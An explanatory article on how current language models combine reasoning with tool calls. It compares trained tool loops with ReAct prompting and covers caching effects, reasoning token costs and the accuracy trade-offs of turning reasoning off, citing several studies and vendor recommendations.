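ReAct needed worked examples in 2022 because the models had to learn its loop of reasoning and acting from the prompt. Developers now train models to request tools in a fixed format, and the models can reason before, between and after the requests.

Claude first reasons and requests a tool, such as a weather service for Paris. The developer's program runs the tool and sends back the result. Claude then reasons again if necessary and either requests another tool or answers. Anthropic treats this whole sequence as one turn. The program has to return Claude's earlier reasoning unchanged with the tool result so that Claude can continue from it. The developer can't read the full reasoning, so the program passes it back in encrypted form.

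The trained loop is less rigid than the original ReAct prompt for factual questions, which put a thought before every action. A Claude model typically does most of its reasoning in the first step and, even at the highest effort levels, may skip reasoning when it only has to process a result. Similarly, Bhambri and colleagues found that several models did as well or better in a household game when all their thoughts came at the start.

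The actions no longer have to happen one at a time either. Claude models can run several searches in parallel, and GPT-6 models can keep reasoning while a tool runs. This shortens the wait when the calls don't depend on one another.

Access to tools still brings large gains. In the comparison by Zhou and colleagues, GPT-5 gained 44 points on GAIA with a ReAct agent. GPT-5 reasons with or without tools, so reasoning alone couldn't replace the facts that the tools supplied. The comparison doesn't show how much the reasoning between tool calls added, because Zhou and colleagues didn't test the tools without it. Anthropic reports that in internal evaluations, letting the model decide when to reason beats its older mode with a fixed reasoning budget, but it gives no figures.

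An old ReAct prompt may cause trouble on a new model because it requires a written thought before each action, and some Claude models may refuse to write out their reasoning. Developers who switch to a current model should probably remove the thought format and use the built-in tool interface.

Changing the effort level on Claude can also reduce what a tool loop saves through prompt caching, because it can invalidate the cache. In Anthropic's example, a second request with the same settings read 3,546 tokens from the cache, but a third at a lower effort level read none and had to store them all again. OpenAI and Anthropic now offer ways to change the effort during a conversation without losing the cache, though Anthropic's is still in beta.

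### When more reasoning costs too much

Reasoning can make an easy question many times more expensive. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5* lists Claude Opus 5.5 at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. At those prices, a thousand questions with 200 input tokens and a five-token answer each cost $0.90 in total without reasoning, $6.90 with 300 reasoning tokens per question, and about $201 with 10,000. OpenAI says its models may use from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens, depending on the problem.

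Reasoning can also use up the whole output cap, in which case the customer pays for it and gets no answer. OpenAI recommends reserving at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and output when first trying these models, so a cap chosen for a model that didn't reason may be far too low.

Developers have tried to reduce unnecessary reasoning by training models to match the amount of reasoning to the question, but models still overdo some work. GPT-6 Astra, for example, tends to run broader tests than a small coding change needs. Claude Opus 5 checks its own work without being told, so an instruction to verify left over from an older model's prompt can make it check too much. Anthropic advises deleting that instruction.

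Forcing a model to reason for longer can also make its answers worse. Althoubi cites a 2025 study by Ghosal and colleagues in which reasoning models became less accurate and gave more varied answers when they were made to continue past the point where they would have stopped.

Turning reasoning off saves these tokens but reduces accuracy by an amount that depends on the task. A chain-of-thought prompt can recover part of the loss. Ariel and colleagues measured the gain from such a prompt for Qwen4-Max with reasoning off, compared with asking the model to answer directly and with forcing it to.

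| Benchmark | Gain over requested answers | Gain over forced answers |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1.4 points | 6.1 points |
| MATH-500 | 2.7 points | 16.0 points |
| BIG-Bench Hard (logic and language tasks) | 8.0 points | 16.2 points |

Compared with simply requesting an answer, the prompt helped most on BIG-Bench Hard, where the model answered at length on only 39% of the questions, compared with more than three quarters on the maths sets. The table doesn't compare either kind of answer with the built-in reasoning mode. On HotpotQA, a chain-of-thought prompt produced a median gain of only 0.7 points across smaller open models.

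Althoubi's results give a rough idea of how much the built-in reasoning mode helps. On every benchmark, turning it off increased the share of questions that a Qwen3 model got right in fewer than half of its attempts. This share grew least on GPQA Diamond, by a factor of 1.4 for the 8-billion-parameter model, and most on the AMC mathematics contest, by a factor of 6.5 for the 32-billion-parameter model. Competition maths needs many steps in sequence, while science questions also depend on knowledge that a longer chain of thought can't supply.

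OpenAI suggests switching reasoning off for voice applications, fast information retrieval and classification, where delay matters and a chain of thought adds little. But Anthropic warns that with reasoning off, Claude Opus 5 occasionally writes a tool request as ordinary text, and Haiku 5.5 can skip a tool call it needs if the developer also asks for output in JSON, a structured data format.
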